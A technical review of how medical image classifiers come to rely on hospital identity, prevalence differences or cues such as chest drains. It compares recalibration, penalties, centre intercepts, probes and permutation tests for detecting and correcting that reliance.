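Temperature scaling, the most popular way to recalibrate a neural network, cannot make this correction. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, and no divisor turns both 0.342 and 0.012 into 0.5. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, therefore also add a constant. They fit the divisor and the constant on existing labelled images, weighting each class by its expected prevalence at the new site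 divided by its prevalence in those images. The new site only has to supply an estimate of its prevalence.

The researchers tested the method on 30 medical image tasks, with up to ten times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. Calibration error stayed close to zero, whereas with temperature scaling alone it grew with the imbalance. Recalibration also cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%, and small errors in the prevalence estimates did little harm. But the researchers created each shift by resampling images from a single dataset, so the disease looked the same before and after, as the method assumes. Their results show that the correction works when this assumption holds, and they still recommend checking the correction on images from the new site.

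*ARMD-Predict* tested the same correction on differences between real hospitals, which are a harder test. It predicted antibiotic resistance, training on three hospitals and testing on a fourth. In the five cases where prevalence differed from the training data by at least three percentage points, the correction reduced the average expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) from 0.061 to 0.037. The error fell in four of the five cases. The correction used the fourth hospital's true resistance rate, which a hospital using the correction in practice would have to estimate.

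Prevalence also affects decisions at a fixed threshold, even if the network has no information about the site. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) trained networks on liver scans from two scanners and tested them on a third, repeating this for each of the three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, appeared in 38%, 61% and 52% of the examinations from the three scanners. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their main network was no more accurate on any scanner than calling every patient free of cirrhosis. Tuning the threshold to each scanner raised accuracy from 62% to 64%, from 39% to 74% and from 48% to 71%. These gains are a best case because the tuning used labels from the test scanner.

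A simpler rule labeled the same share of examinations positive as in the training data. It helped on two scanners but lowered accuracy on the first from 62% to 54%. The training data for the first scanner's test came from the other two, where about 59% of examinations showed cirrhosis, so the rule flagged far too many patients.

### Two corrections for chest drains

Kina and Petersen tested their corrections on networks that detect pneumothorax, with the chest drain as the misleading cue. In the training films, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without one.

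The first correction is a penalty during training. For diseased films, it compares the average score of those with a drain to the average score of those without. It does the same for healthy films:

penalty = ½ × (standard deviation of the groups' average scores among diseased films) + ½ × (the same among healthy films)

Suppose diseased films have an average score of 0.8 with a drain and 0.5 without, and healthy films average 0.4 with a drain and 0.1 without. Within each label, the two averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the penalty is 0.15. Training adds the penalty, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the usual error. The penalty is zero when a drain makes no difference to the average score of films with the same label. This requirement is looser than making the features independent of the drain, because only the average final scores have to match.

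A small batch may contain no films from one of the four combinations of drain and disease, so that combination has no average. Kina and Petersen therefore also tried a version that stores the scores of all training films and calculates the averages from those.

The second correction, applied after training, fits separate calibration curves for films with drains and films without. The curves are fitted on validation films, weighted so that diseased and healthy films have equal total weight within each group. Each new film's score is then adjusted using the curve for its group, which requires knowing whether the patient has a drain.

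The researchers measured two AUCs. The aligned AUC compares diseased films with a drain to healthy films without one, and the misaligned AUC compares diseased films without a drain to healthy films with one. A classifier that detected only drains would have an aligned AUC of 1 and a misaligned AUC of 0.

| Network and films | Aligned AUC, standard training | Misaligned AUC, standard training | Aligned AUC, recalibrated | Misaligned AUC, recalibrated |
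|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.731 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

SIIM-ACR is another public collection of chest films. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are foundation models. The researchers kept them frozen and trained a small classifier on their features.

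In the first row, recalibration raised the misaligned AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered the aligned AUC from 0.995 to 0.73. Both AUCs are computed from pairs of one film with a drain and one without. An increasing calibration curve preserves the order of films within each group, so recalibration could change these AUCs only by shifting one group's scores relative to the other's. It did not improve the ranking among patients with drains or among those without.

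The original figures fit the calibration account well. In the training films, the odds of pneumothorax were nine times as high with a drain as without. If a perfectly calibrated classifier had an AUC of 0.77 within each group and its log likelihood ratio followed a normal distribution, a ninefold offset would give it an aligned AUC of 0.99 and a misaligned AUC of 0.23. The DenseNet could therefore have produced its poor misaligned score while still making good use of the lungs.

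With the two frozen models, recalibration overcorrected, leaving the misaligned AUC well above the aligned one. It also slightly worsened networks trained with the penalty. With MedImageInsight, for example, the version of the penalty that uses stored scores gave an AUC of 0.773 on aligned films and 0.890 on misaligned films, and recalibration changed these to 0.683 and 0.943. Kina and Petersen do not explain this.

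### Whether the final layer is to blame

Kina and Petersen infer that the shortcut damages the network's final classification layers more than its features. Recalibration changes only the output, yet it recovered an AUC of 0.73 on misaligned films, so the features must still contain information about the disease.

The experiment does not show whether the features are as good as they would have been without the shortcut, because the researchers did not train a DenseNet on films where drains and disease were unrelated. The frozen models averaged about 0.81 across the two AUCs after recalibration, so these films contain more information about pneumothorax than the DenseNet used. The difference might come from the shortcut or from the foundation models' much larger pretraining.

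The comparison with *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only the final layer on a small balanced set, also complicates the inference. This method should have worked about as well as recalibration if the final layer were the whole problem, but the retrained DenseNet had an aligned AUC of 0.806 and a misaligned AUC of 0.452. Kina and Petersen conclude that retraining is unnecessary. However, the balanced set may have been too small to train a good layer, since only about 144 of the 577 validation films were misaligned.

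The evidence is limited because each test set had only 100 films, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. With so few films, an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, and the published spread across ten training runs does not include this uncertainty. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be chance, but chance might explain the overshoot in the frozen models and the lead over the best earlier method, an adversarial one whose two AUCs on CheXpert were 0.691 and 0.675.

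The CheXpert drain labels came mostly from another classifier, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 films. The researchers kept only the films on which that classifier was most confident, so drains in the experiment were probably easier to recognise than in ordinary practice.

Correcting for hospitals also differs from correcting for drains. A drain is a single object, whereas a hospital's equipment can change the whole film and perhaps how the disease appears in it. A patient's hospital is easier to identify, since the software can record where a film was made but may have no record of whether the patient has a drain. However, a new hospital has no calibration curve, and recalibration would not change how patients are ranked within any one hospital.

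### The case for using the base rate

When a hospital was in the training data and its prevalence is stable, its base rate helps estimate a patient's probability of pneumonia. Suppose a network for Mount Sinai and the NIH calculated every film's probability using their pooled prevalence of 10.3%. A film with a likelihood ratio of 10 would score 53% at both hospitals. The correct probability is 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH, so doctors at the NIH would treat many healthy patients as likely to have pneumonia.

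Prevalence can also help rank patients from different hospitals who share a resource. For example, if a reading service puts films from several hospitals in one queue and wants to read the most likely cases first, it should take each hospital's prevalence into account.

Clinical risk models offer a way to do this openly. These models usually predict an outcome from a few recorded measurements, such as age and test results. When the data come from several centres, researchers can give each one a *centre-specific intercept*, an amount added to the log-odds of every patient there:

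log-odds of disease = overall intercept + centre intercept + contributions from the patient's measurements

In a *random-intercept model*, the centre intercepts follow a normal distribution, and fitting pulls the estimates for small centres towards the average. The intercept works like a site offset, except that it comes from the patient's record and anyone can read its value.

In *Does ignoring clustering in multicenter data influence the performance of prediction models?*, Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues (2018) tested models with and without centre intercepts on simulated patients from 20 centres. When the centres differed strongly, the calibration of a standard model without these intercepts varied widely between centres. The variance of the errors in log-odds was 0.89 without centre intercepts and 0.05 with them. When the centres were similar, the choice of model made little difference.

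Including the centre can also improve the estimates for other predictors. Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction models for clustered data*, predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery for 1,642 patients of 19 anaesthetists, treating each anaesthetist as a centre. Some anaesthetists used gas much more than others. In a standard model, gas appeared to have almost no effect on the log-odds of nausea (−0.03), but adding an intercept for each anaesthetist changed the estimate to 0.19. Both estimates were uncertain, but we would expect this change if differences between anaesthetists had been hiding the effect.

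### The case against it

A centre intercept, like any constant site offset, cannot help distinguish between patients at the same centre, and both clinical studies found this. In the table, the surgery figures come from the patients used to build the model, and the ovarian figures from later patients.

| Study | Pooled AUC without centre intercepts | Pooled AUC with them | Within-centre AUC without them | Within-centre AUC with them |
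|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea after surgery, 19 anaesthetists | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Ovarian tumours, 15 centres | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A higher pooled AUC is therefore a poor reason to include the hospital's identity in a model. In *ARMD-Predict*, adding it changed the median AUC by less than 0.001, and the released models do not use it.

Intercepts also go out of date. Wynants and colleagues built their ovarian model on 3,506 women who attended 21 centres between 1997 and 2007, 27% of whom had cancer. They tested it on 2,224 women who attended 15 of the same centres between 2009 and 2012. Of these women, 41% had cancer, and the rate had risen in 12 of the 15 centres. On average within centres, the odds of cancer were 1.3 times what the model with centre intercepts predicted and 1.5 times what the standard model predicted, so in this case using outdated centre intercepts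 was better than using no centre intercepts.

A similar change could do more damage in an image classifier. A hospital that opens a pneumonia ward can update an intercept in a table, but an offset learned from pixels keeps its old value until somebody recalibrates or retrains the network. The network might also start applying Mount Sinai's offset to NIH films if the NIH bought similar scanners, even though the NIH's patients had not changed.

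Correcting for prevalence also means that patients at low-prevalence hospitals need stronger evidence from the image to be classified as positive. A single threshold of 50% minimises the number of errors, but a screening programme where missed cases matter more than false alarms would need a lower one, especially where the disease is rare.

The most serious objection is that a risk model has no intercept for a hospital outside its training data, so its users must choose one. Wynants and colleagues list several options, including the average intercept, one estimated from the new hospital's prevalence, and one borrowed from a similar hospital. Falconieri, Van Calster and colleagues (*Developing risk models for multicenter data using standard logistic regression*, 2020) found in simulations that random-intercept models were better calibrated than standard ones even at a new hospital.

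An image classifier makes this choice implicitly, by giving each film an offset based on its resemblance to films from known hospitals. That resemblance may be unrelated to the new hospital's prevalence. If the offset varies from film to film, it also distorts the ranking of patients within the new hospital, which a single calibration curve cannot correct.

### When to record the site explicitly

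When a prediction should account for the base rate, a recorded site term is usually better than one inferred from pixels, because users can inspect, update and remove it. An inferred offset is easiest to justify when the model will stay at its training hospitals, the differences in prevalence will last and no reliable record of the site is available. If the pixels are useful because they reveal the ward, it is better to record the ward.

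ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian mass is cancerous, uses a recorded term of this kind. One of its predictors is whether the examination took place in an oncology centre. Timmerman, Valentin and colleagues (2026) explain in their guidelines, *Terms, definitions and measurements to describe the sonographic features of adnexal tumors*, that the main purpose of this predictor is to improve calibration. Without the term, the estimated risk would on average be too low in oncology centres, where cancer is more common, and too high elsewhere.

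They define the term by referral rather than by building. A patient whom doctors have not referred for cancer care, and who is scanned outside the oncology unit, counts as a non-oncology patient even if the unit that scans her belongs to the same hospital. Referral is closer than the hospital's name to the cause of the difference in prevalence. This definition also gives a new centre a usable value straight away, provided that its oncology patients resemble those at the original centres.

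Correcting a score for the recorded hospital's prevalence can count the base rate twice if the network already infers the hospital. For the film with a likelihood ratio of 10, a network that recognises Mount Sinai already gives a score of 84%. If the hospital assumes that this score reflects the pooled prevalence of 10.3% and corrects it for its own prevalence of 34.2%, the score rises to 96%. The same mistake at the NIH lowers a correct 11% to 1.3%. A team can avoid this at known hospitals by fitting a calibration curve to the network's scores at each one. For use elsewhere, it should first train the network on balanced data to minimise the offset that the network infers.

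A new hospital then has to estimate its own prevalence, which takes more patients than correcting a scanner's effect on a measurement. *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses charts to compare people's brain measurements with what is normal for their age. At six new sites, calibrating the charts with scans of about 20 healthy people gave most of the improvement, and increasing the sample to 100 added only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

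If a disease has a prevalence of 10%, a random sample of 20 patients would contain about two cases, so the estimated odds of disease could easily be wrong by a factor of four. With 200 patients, the 95% margin is still a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and with 1,000 it is about 1.2. The sample must also come from the patients who will use the service, not from a collection enriched with positive cases.

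## Testing whether reliance on the hospital is gone or hidden

After balancing, penalising or recalibrating a classifier, a team needs to know whether its scores still depend on the hospital. A hypothetical classifier with a known offset shows what each test can detect.

Two sites, A and B, supply 10,000 test images each. At each site, diseased images score on average 0.95 standard deviations higher than healthy ones, which gives a within-site AUC of 0.75. The classifier also adds two standard deviations to the score of every image from site A. Prevalence is 9.9% at A and 0.1% at B, as in the most unbalanced cohort that Zech and colleagues engineered. The offset multiplies the odds of disease implied by a score by 6.7. The actual odds are 110 times higher at A than at B, so the classifier uses the site much less than an ideal predictor would.

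| Test | Without the offset | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within each site | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pooled AUC, prevalence as in training | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Pooled AUC, equal prevalence | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pooled AUC, prevalence reversed | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Diseased images flagged at A and B | 68% and 68% | 93% and 30% |
| Healthy images flagged at A and B | 32% and 32% | 70% and 7% |
| AUC for telling A from B by the score, same label | 0.50 | 0.92 |

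### Within-site AUC

The within-site AUC measures how well the classifier ranks patients at one hospital, so adding the same amount to every score there doesn't change it. *ARMD-Predict* shows this with real hospitals. Correcting its scores for the resistance rate at a left-out hospital changed the calibration but not the AUC, because the correction kept the scores in the same order.

The within-site AUC therefore shows whether a remedy has damaged the detection of disease, but not whether it has removed the offset. A perfect remedy for the invented classifier would leave the within-site AUC at 0.75 and lower the pooled AUC from 0.87 to 0.75. A team that looked only at the pooled AUC on a confounded test set would conclude that the remedy had made the classifier worse.

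### Error rates at one threshold

An offset is visible when every site uses the same threshold, but choosing a separate threshold for each site would hide it. The table uses the average score on a balanced test set as the threshold. With the offset, the classifier detects 93% of diseased images at A and 30% at B, and wrongly flags 70% of healthy images at A and 7% at B.

It is important to compare sites on both diseased and healthy images. If the classifier flags a larger share of both at site A, that suggests an offset in its scores there. Sicker patients at A would raise the share of diseased images flagged, but should not raise the share of healthy ones. Better recognition of disease at A would lead the classifier to flag more of the diseased images and fewer of the healthy ones.

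Even then, "healthy" may mean different things at the two sites. A film labelled "no pneumonia" from an intensive-care unit may show fluid, tubes or a collapsed lung, any of which could raise the score even if the classifier does not detect the hospital. The cleanest comparison would use scans of the same people at both sites. Rahbar cites a brain-imaging study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this and found that differences in equipment and in the people recruited were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study. Few pooled collections contain such scans.

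### Balanced and reversed test sets

A balanced test set has the same prevalence at every site, so an offset no longer helps. A reversed test set swaps the high and low prevalences that the sites had in training, so the offset hurts performance. The invented classifier's pooled AUC falls to 0.68 on the balanced set and to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on the reversed set.

A team can calculate both results without discarding images. The AUC is 0.75 for pairs from the same site, 0.98 for a diseased image from A against a healthy one from B, and 0.23 for a diseased image from B against a healthy one from A. The pooled AUC for any mix of sites and prevalences is a weighted average of these three AUCs. When the sites are the same size and have equal prevalence, the four combinations of sites have equal weight, so the pooled AUC is 0.68.

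The 0.68 is hard to interpret alone, because a classifier with no offset and poor disease detection could have the same score. It points to an offset only when compared with the 0.75 within each site. The gap between the two cross-site AUCs is a more direct sign, and here it is 0.98 − 0.23 = 0.75, close to the 0.77 that Kina and Petersen found with chest drains.

*DDxBasis* uses this gap to test reliance. For view position, the gap is 0.225 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.242). A classifier with a within-group AUC of 0.75 would produce that gap with an offset of about half a standard deviation, a quarter of the offset at site A.

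Measuring a small gap requires many misaligned cases. Site B has only ten diseased images, so the AUC of 0.23 has a 95% margin of about ±0.14, which is precise enough to detect a large offset but not to rule out a small one. For an AUC near 0.75, a margin of ±0.05 would require about 90 diseased patients from B.

A gap can also come from a real difference in severity. If diseased lungs look worse at A, a diseased image from A will score higher than a healthy one from B more often than a diseased image from B scores higher than a healthy one from A, even if the classifier ignores the site.

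Some remedies look less useful when the test set represents the patients a team will use the model on. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) trained models on biased samples of brain scans and tested them on unbiased ones. One experiment predicted age, with scanning site as the confounder, and another predicted a cognitive score, with sex as the confounder. For the two experiments combined, neither weighting the data nor subtracting the confounder's effect from the images predicted better than ignoring the confounder. Adding the confounder as an input made predictions worse.

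### A fresh probe within each label

The tests so far use only the classifier's scores. A probe can also show whether the classifier's features still contain information about the hospital. Researchers should train the probe after the classifier is finished and run it separately on diseased and healthy images.

A new probe is necessary because an adversary can fail to detect information that the features still contain. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, with dialect as a stand-in for race. All groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, and the information seemed to be gone. The researchers then froze the features and trained a new classifier with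 a design identical to the adversary's. It was right 56.0% of the time on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Without an adversary, the figure on the original test data was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information. Using five adversaries at once reduced the figure to 54.8%. Larger adversaries and stronger penalties helped on some tasks but not others, and no setting removed all of the information. The adversary's score is therefore poor evidence that a penalty has worked, even when the later probe is no more powerful than the adversary.

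*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang on frozen features from UNI, a pathology model. An adversarial step reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the review, this does not mean that all irrelevant variation is gone.

A probe can also seem to detect the site when it is detecting the disease. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the site features alone would identify the site perfectly. Training favours the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the hardest cases. If disease is correlated with site in those cases, giving the disease features some weight widens the margin without improving accuracy.

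Their experiments with text also show why a probe's score after adversarial training is ambiguous. The score stopped near the level that could be reached from the label alone. A network that had removed the unwanted cue would give this result, but one that still contained it could too. Testing the probe separately on the examples with each label avoids this ambiguity.

Rahbar recommends two further controls, running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw image. A probe identified the site with a score of 0.948 from a network pretrained on brain scans and 0.956 from one with random weights, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shrunken raw image gave 0.95 for site and 0.33 for sex. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis preserved at least 95% of the site score. Without the controls, the pretrained network's score would look like a result of pretraining.

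### A site can be encoded without being used

A network with random weights has not learned to diagnose, so its 0.956 cannot show that it uses the site for diagnosis. A network that encodes the site could rely on it, but the encoding alone does not show that it does. In the invented example, a classifier with no offset could have a feature that identifies the site perfectly but has zero weight in the final score. A probe of its features would then identify the site every time, while every AUC in the table stayed at 0.75.

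Probing only the final score gives more relevant evidence, because the score is what the doctor sees. With the offset, a healthy image from hospital A scores higher than a healthy image from hospital B 92% of the time, compared with 50% without it. Other differences between the hospitals' patients could also cause such a gap.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues varied how much a network encoded a possible shortcut, the patient's age, while it learned to detect pleural effusion on NIH chest films. They gave the network a second output that predicted age and multiplied that output's training signal by a chosen number. Positive values encouraged the network to encode age, and negative values discouraged it, as in gradient reversal. They trained 125 networks, using 25 values with five random starts each.

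For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a probe could predict age from the features and how much the error rates changed with age among patients with the same label. If the network uses age as a shortcut, the networks that encode age better should have more unequal error rates. Because a larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding, a shortcut appears as a negative correlation:

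| Training data | Correlation between error in predicting age and inequality of error rates | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link with age | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin photographs | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The experiment also shows that how well a network encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Among networks from which the probe could predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by about 47% in those trained on data with the stronger link.

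The acne result is less clear than the effusion ones. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the classifier encoded age strongly, and its errors were very uneven across ages. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But the correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the two results fall just on either side of the usual significance threshold. A safer conclusion is that the acne test gave no clear evidence of a shortcut.

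A team could run the same test with the hospital in place of age, but the test needs networks that vary in how strongly they encode the hospital. Hospitals may be too easy to recognise for that. Compton and colleagues could identify them almost perfectly even from networks trained at a single site. If every network encodes the hospital that well, there is hardly any variation to correlate with the errors. The test also takes many training runs, and it detects whether a shortcut is present but not how large it is.

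Later methods are designed to avoid that drawback. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a way to search images for cues that an already trained model may be using, but its evidence is correlational. Editing the cue, as *DDxBasis* did with the corners of rotated films, gives stronger evidence. This is hard to do for hospital cues because nobody can remove every trace of a scanner while leaving the lungs unchanged.

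Removing a cue that a classifier does not use can harm the classifier. Kumar and colleagues started with text classifiers that did not use an unwanted cue and applied a method that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the features it finds. When the cue was correlated with the label, the method eventually reduced accuracy to chance on one task and to below 60% on two others. On artificial text, stopping as soon as accuracy began to fall was also unsafe. In one case, the classifier at that point relied on the cue more than the original had, and altering the cue changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Adversarial training could also make a classifier start using a cue it had not used before.

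### Retraining the last layer

Another way to study reliance is deep feature reweighting, which keeps the features and retrains only the final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fit the new layer on held-out images in which every combination of label and cue is equally common.

On photographs of land and water birds, where the background was a misleading cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On celebrity photographs, where gender was a misleading cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

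The features were the same before and after, so a probe trained on them would detect the background equally well. Only the classifier's use of the background had changed. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration that probing the features cannot show whether a remedy has worked.

Another experiment supports the view that the network had already learned about the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained on the misleading photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 94.7% for one trained on balanced photographs. But these networks had been pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which probably taught them a lot about birds. The new layer could not recover the label well in artificial images where a simple cue always agreed with a much harder label, as happens in label nesting when the disease is hard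 to see.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but the resulting classifier was still susceptible to spurious correlations. The retrained DenseNet in the later study by Kina and Petersen had the same weakness.

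Retraining needs enough misaligned cases to fit the new layer. In the invented example, a held-out set of 10,000 images from each site contains ten diseased images from B. Balancing all four combinations of hospital and disease status would leave 40 images. The final layer of a DenseNet-121 has more than a thousand weights, so the result would depend heavily on which 40 patients were included. If retraining fails with so few images, the features may still contain plenty of information about the disease.

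### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles part of the data many times to find out which results could arise by chance. When site is the confounder, the test can shuffle either labels within each site or site names within each label, and these two shuffles test different hypotheses.

Shuffling labels within each site breaks the connection between image and disease but keeps each site's prevalence. The invented classifier has a pooled AUC of 0.87. If a team keeps the classifier's scores and shuffles the labels within sites, the AUC averages about 0.72, so most of the apparent success remains even when the labels have no connection to the lungs. The drop from 0.87 still shows that the classifier detects some disease. Rao and colleagues used restricted shuffling to test whether a model had learned the target at all when a confounder was present.

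Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, proposed using the shuffled average to measure how much a model had learned from the confounder. Their version retrains the model each time:

1. Divide people into groups with the same value of the confounder.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group, in both the training and the test data.
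3. Train a new model on the shuffled training data and calculate its AUC on the shuffled test data.
4. Repeat many times and compare the results with the original AUC.

They applied this to classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking, with age and sex as confounders. The original AUCs were above 0.81, but the shuffled AUCs centred around 0.7. They estimated that the AUC without confounding would be about 0.66. When they matched patients and healthy volunteers on age and sex, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.5. Weighting reduced the confounding but did not remove it, probably because the simple formula behind the weights fitted the data badly.

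The same group later found that the shuffled result is a flawed measure because it mixes the confounder's contribution with some of the real effect of disease (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, 2019). For example, the invented classifier without its offset doesn't use the site, yet its shuffled AUC averages 0.51 instead of 0.50 because images that look diseased are more common at A. With prevalences of 60% and 10%, as at North and South, the average would be about 0.57. A shuffled AUC above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the classifier uses the site.

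Retraining on shuffled labels can also mislead when hospitals are easy to recognise. The network will learn to recognise them because it has nothing else to learn, and its AUC will approach the site-only baseline, here 0.76, even if the original network relied mostly on the lungs. The result shows what the training procedure can learn from the site, but not how much the finished classifier relies on it.

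The 2019 paper proposes testing whether the score still depends on the confounder among people with the same label. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed this idea into the *partial confounder test*, which doesn't require retraining the model. The test shuffles the confounder while preserving its relationship with the label, then checks whether the real confounder explains more of the variation in scores than the shuffled copies do. With two labels, this is much like shuffling site names separately among diseased and healthy patients.

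In the invented example, the site explains about half of the variation in scores among healthy images when the offset is present and none when it is absent, a difference the test would detect easily. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the test detected confounding at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained about 4% of the variation in predictions. That 4% corresponds roughly to an offset of 0.4 standard deviations between two sites of equal size. With 50 people, the test could miss a confounder that explained 12% of the variation in up to half of the simulations.

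Spisak also applied the test to classifiers that predict autism from brain activity in 866 people scanned at several centres:

| Correction for centre | AUC | Variation in predictions explained by centre | P-value of the partial confounder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 16.9% | < 0.0001 |
| ComBat | 0.75 | 5.0% | 0.009 |
| Subtracting each centre's effect from the features | 0.75 | 0.4% | 1.0 |

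ComBat raised the AUC and removed most of the bias, but checking only the AUC would have missed the bias that remained. The P-value of 1.0 in the last row means that practically every shuffled copy was more closely related to the predictions than the real centre was. This may be a sign of overcorrection rather than complete success, because the correction may have made predictions more alike across centres than a classifier that ignored centre would. Subtracting centre averages can do this when the centres differ in their share of patients with autism. The test detects only relationships that are too strong, so it cannot flag overcorrection.

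The companion *full confounder test* checks whether the confounder could explain all of the classifier's success, as shuffling labels within sites does. A low P-value on the partial test is evidence of bias, whereas a low P-value on the full test is evidence that the model has learned something besides the confounder. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study using UK Biobank data, ran both tests.

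Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, use restricted shuffling to measure bias before deciding which variables to correct for, because correcting for every recorded variable can do harm. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* uses a related test for datasets with several recordings of each person, where a model may recognise the person instead of the disease.

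When sites are simple categories with enough images, within-site AUCs and differences in scores are easier to interpret than a permutation test because they measure the size of an effect. A permutation test is mainly useful for checking whether chance could explain that effect.

### The external test

At a new hospital, as at Indiana, an offset lowers the AUC only if it varies between images. The invented classifier would still have an AUC of 0.75 at site C if every image's score there rose by the same amount. If half of C's scanners resembled those at A, so that half of its images scored two standard deviations higher regardless of disease, the AUC would fall to 0.68.

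The cause of a drop in performance is also unclear, since the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow different rules. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes the same point about hospital-dependent performance in general. Checking error rates at the threshold chosen in advance can reveal scores that are too high or too low across the whole hospital.

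### Where reliance can remain hidden

The tests compare only recorded groups. If A and B were unrecorded wards of one hospital, that hospital's AUC of 0.87 would look like good disease detection, even after balancing between hospitals. The 2018 study by Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a similar problem with age. The permutation test detected much less confounding when they divided people into two age groups than when they used four.

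In a separate dataset of 999 people, Spisak found that a model's predictions of intelligence test scores from brain activity depended on when in the project each person had been scanned. Spisak could no longer detect this bias after either applying ComBat or subtracting the effect of the scanning period.

Offsets can also cancel on average. Suppose the classifier adds two standard deviations to the scores of half of A's images, those from a portable machine, and subtracts two from the rest. The average scores at A and B match for each label, so Kina and Petersen's penalty would be zero and a test that compares averages would find no difference. But if the choice of machine is unrelated to disease, the AUC within A falls to 0.63. With the threshold halfway between the diseased and healthy averages, the classifier flags 47% of healthy images at A and 32% at B. If the portable machine scans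 sicker patients, the AUC within A could rise instead, and only a comparison within each machine would reveal the problem.

Finally, a team can choose a biased model by tuning it on biased data. If the validation images have the same unequal prevalence as the training images, the invented classifier scores 0.87 with its offset and 0.75 without it, so tuning by pooled AUC selects the offset. Kina and Petersen instead tune their methods to maximise the harmonic mean of the aligned and misaligned AUCs:

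harmonic mean = 2 × aligned AUC × misaligned AUC ÷ (aligned AUC + misaligned AUC)

The harmonic mean is 0.37 with the offset and 0.75 without it. An ordinary average would be 0.61 with the offset, because the high aligned AUC would partly make up for the low misaligned one. The harmonic mean works on confounded validation data, but it requires enough misaligned cases and knowledge of which site or ward each image came from.

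### What the results allow a team to conclude

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Pooled AUC well above the within-site AUCs | Comparisons between sites raise the score, through an offset, real differences in severity, or both |
| Same within-site AUC after a remedy | The remedy has not harmed the ranking within sites, but the offset may remain |
| More diseased and more healthy images flagged at one site, same threshold | An offset is likely, unless the "healthy" patients there have other illnesses |
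| Aligned AUC well above misaligned AUC, within-site AUCs similar | The scores favour one site; if severity is also similar, this is strong evidence of reliance |
| Gap between aligned and misaligned AUCs near zero, with a narrow confidence interval | No important offset between the recorded sites, though one may remain between wards or scanners |
| Adversary at chance, fresh probe above chance within each label | The site is still encoded, and its use is unknown |
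| Probe identifies the site, but scores do not differ by site within each label | The site is encoded, with no sign of a constant offset |
| Probe at chance, but misaligned cases still do worse | The probe may be too weak, or severity may differ; the remedy has not been shown to work |
| No significant result on a partial confounder test with few patients | No conclusion |
| External AUC holds, but error rates at the fixed threshold change | The ranking transfers, but the scores need recalibration |
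| External AUC falls | The classifier works less well there, for a reason that the test does not identify |
| Every site has only one label | None of these tests can separate disease from site without new images |
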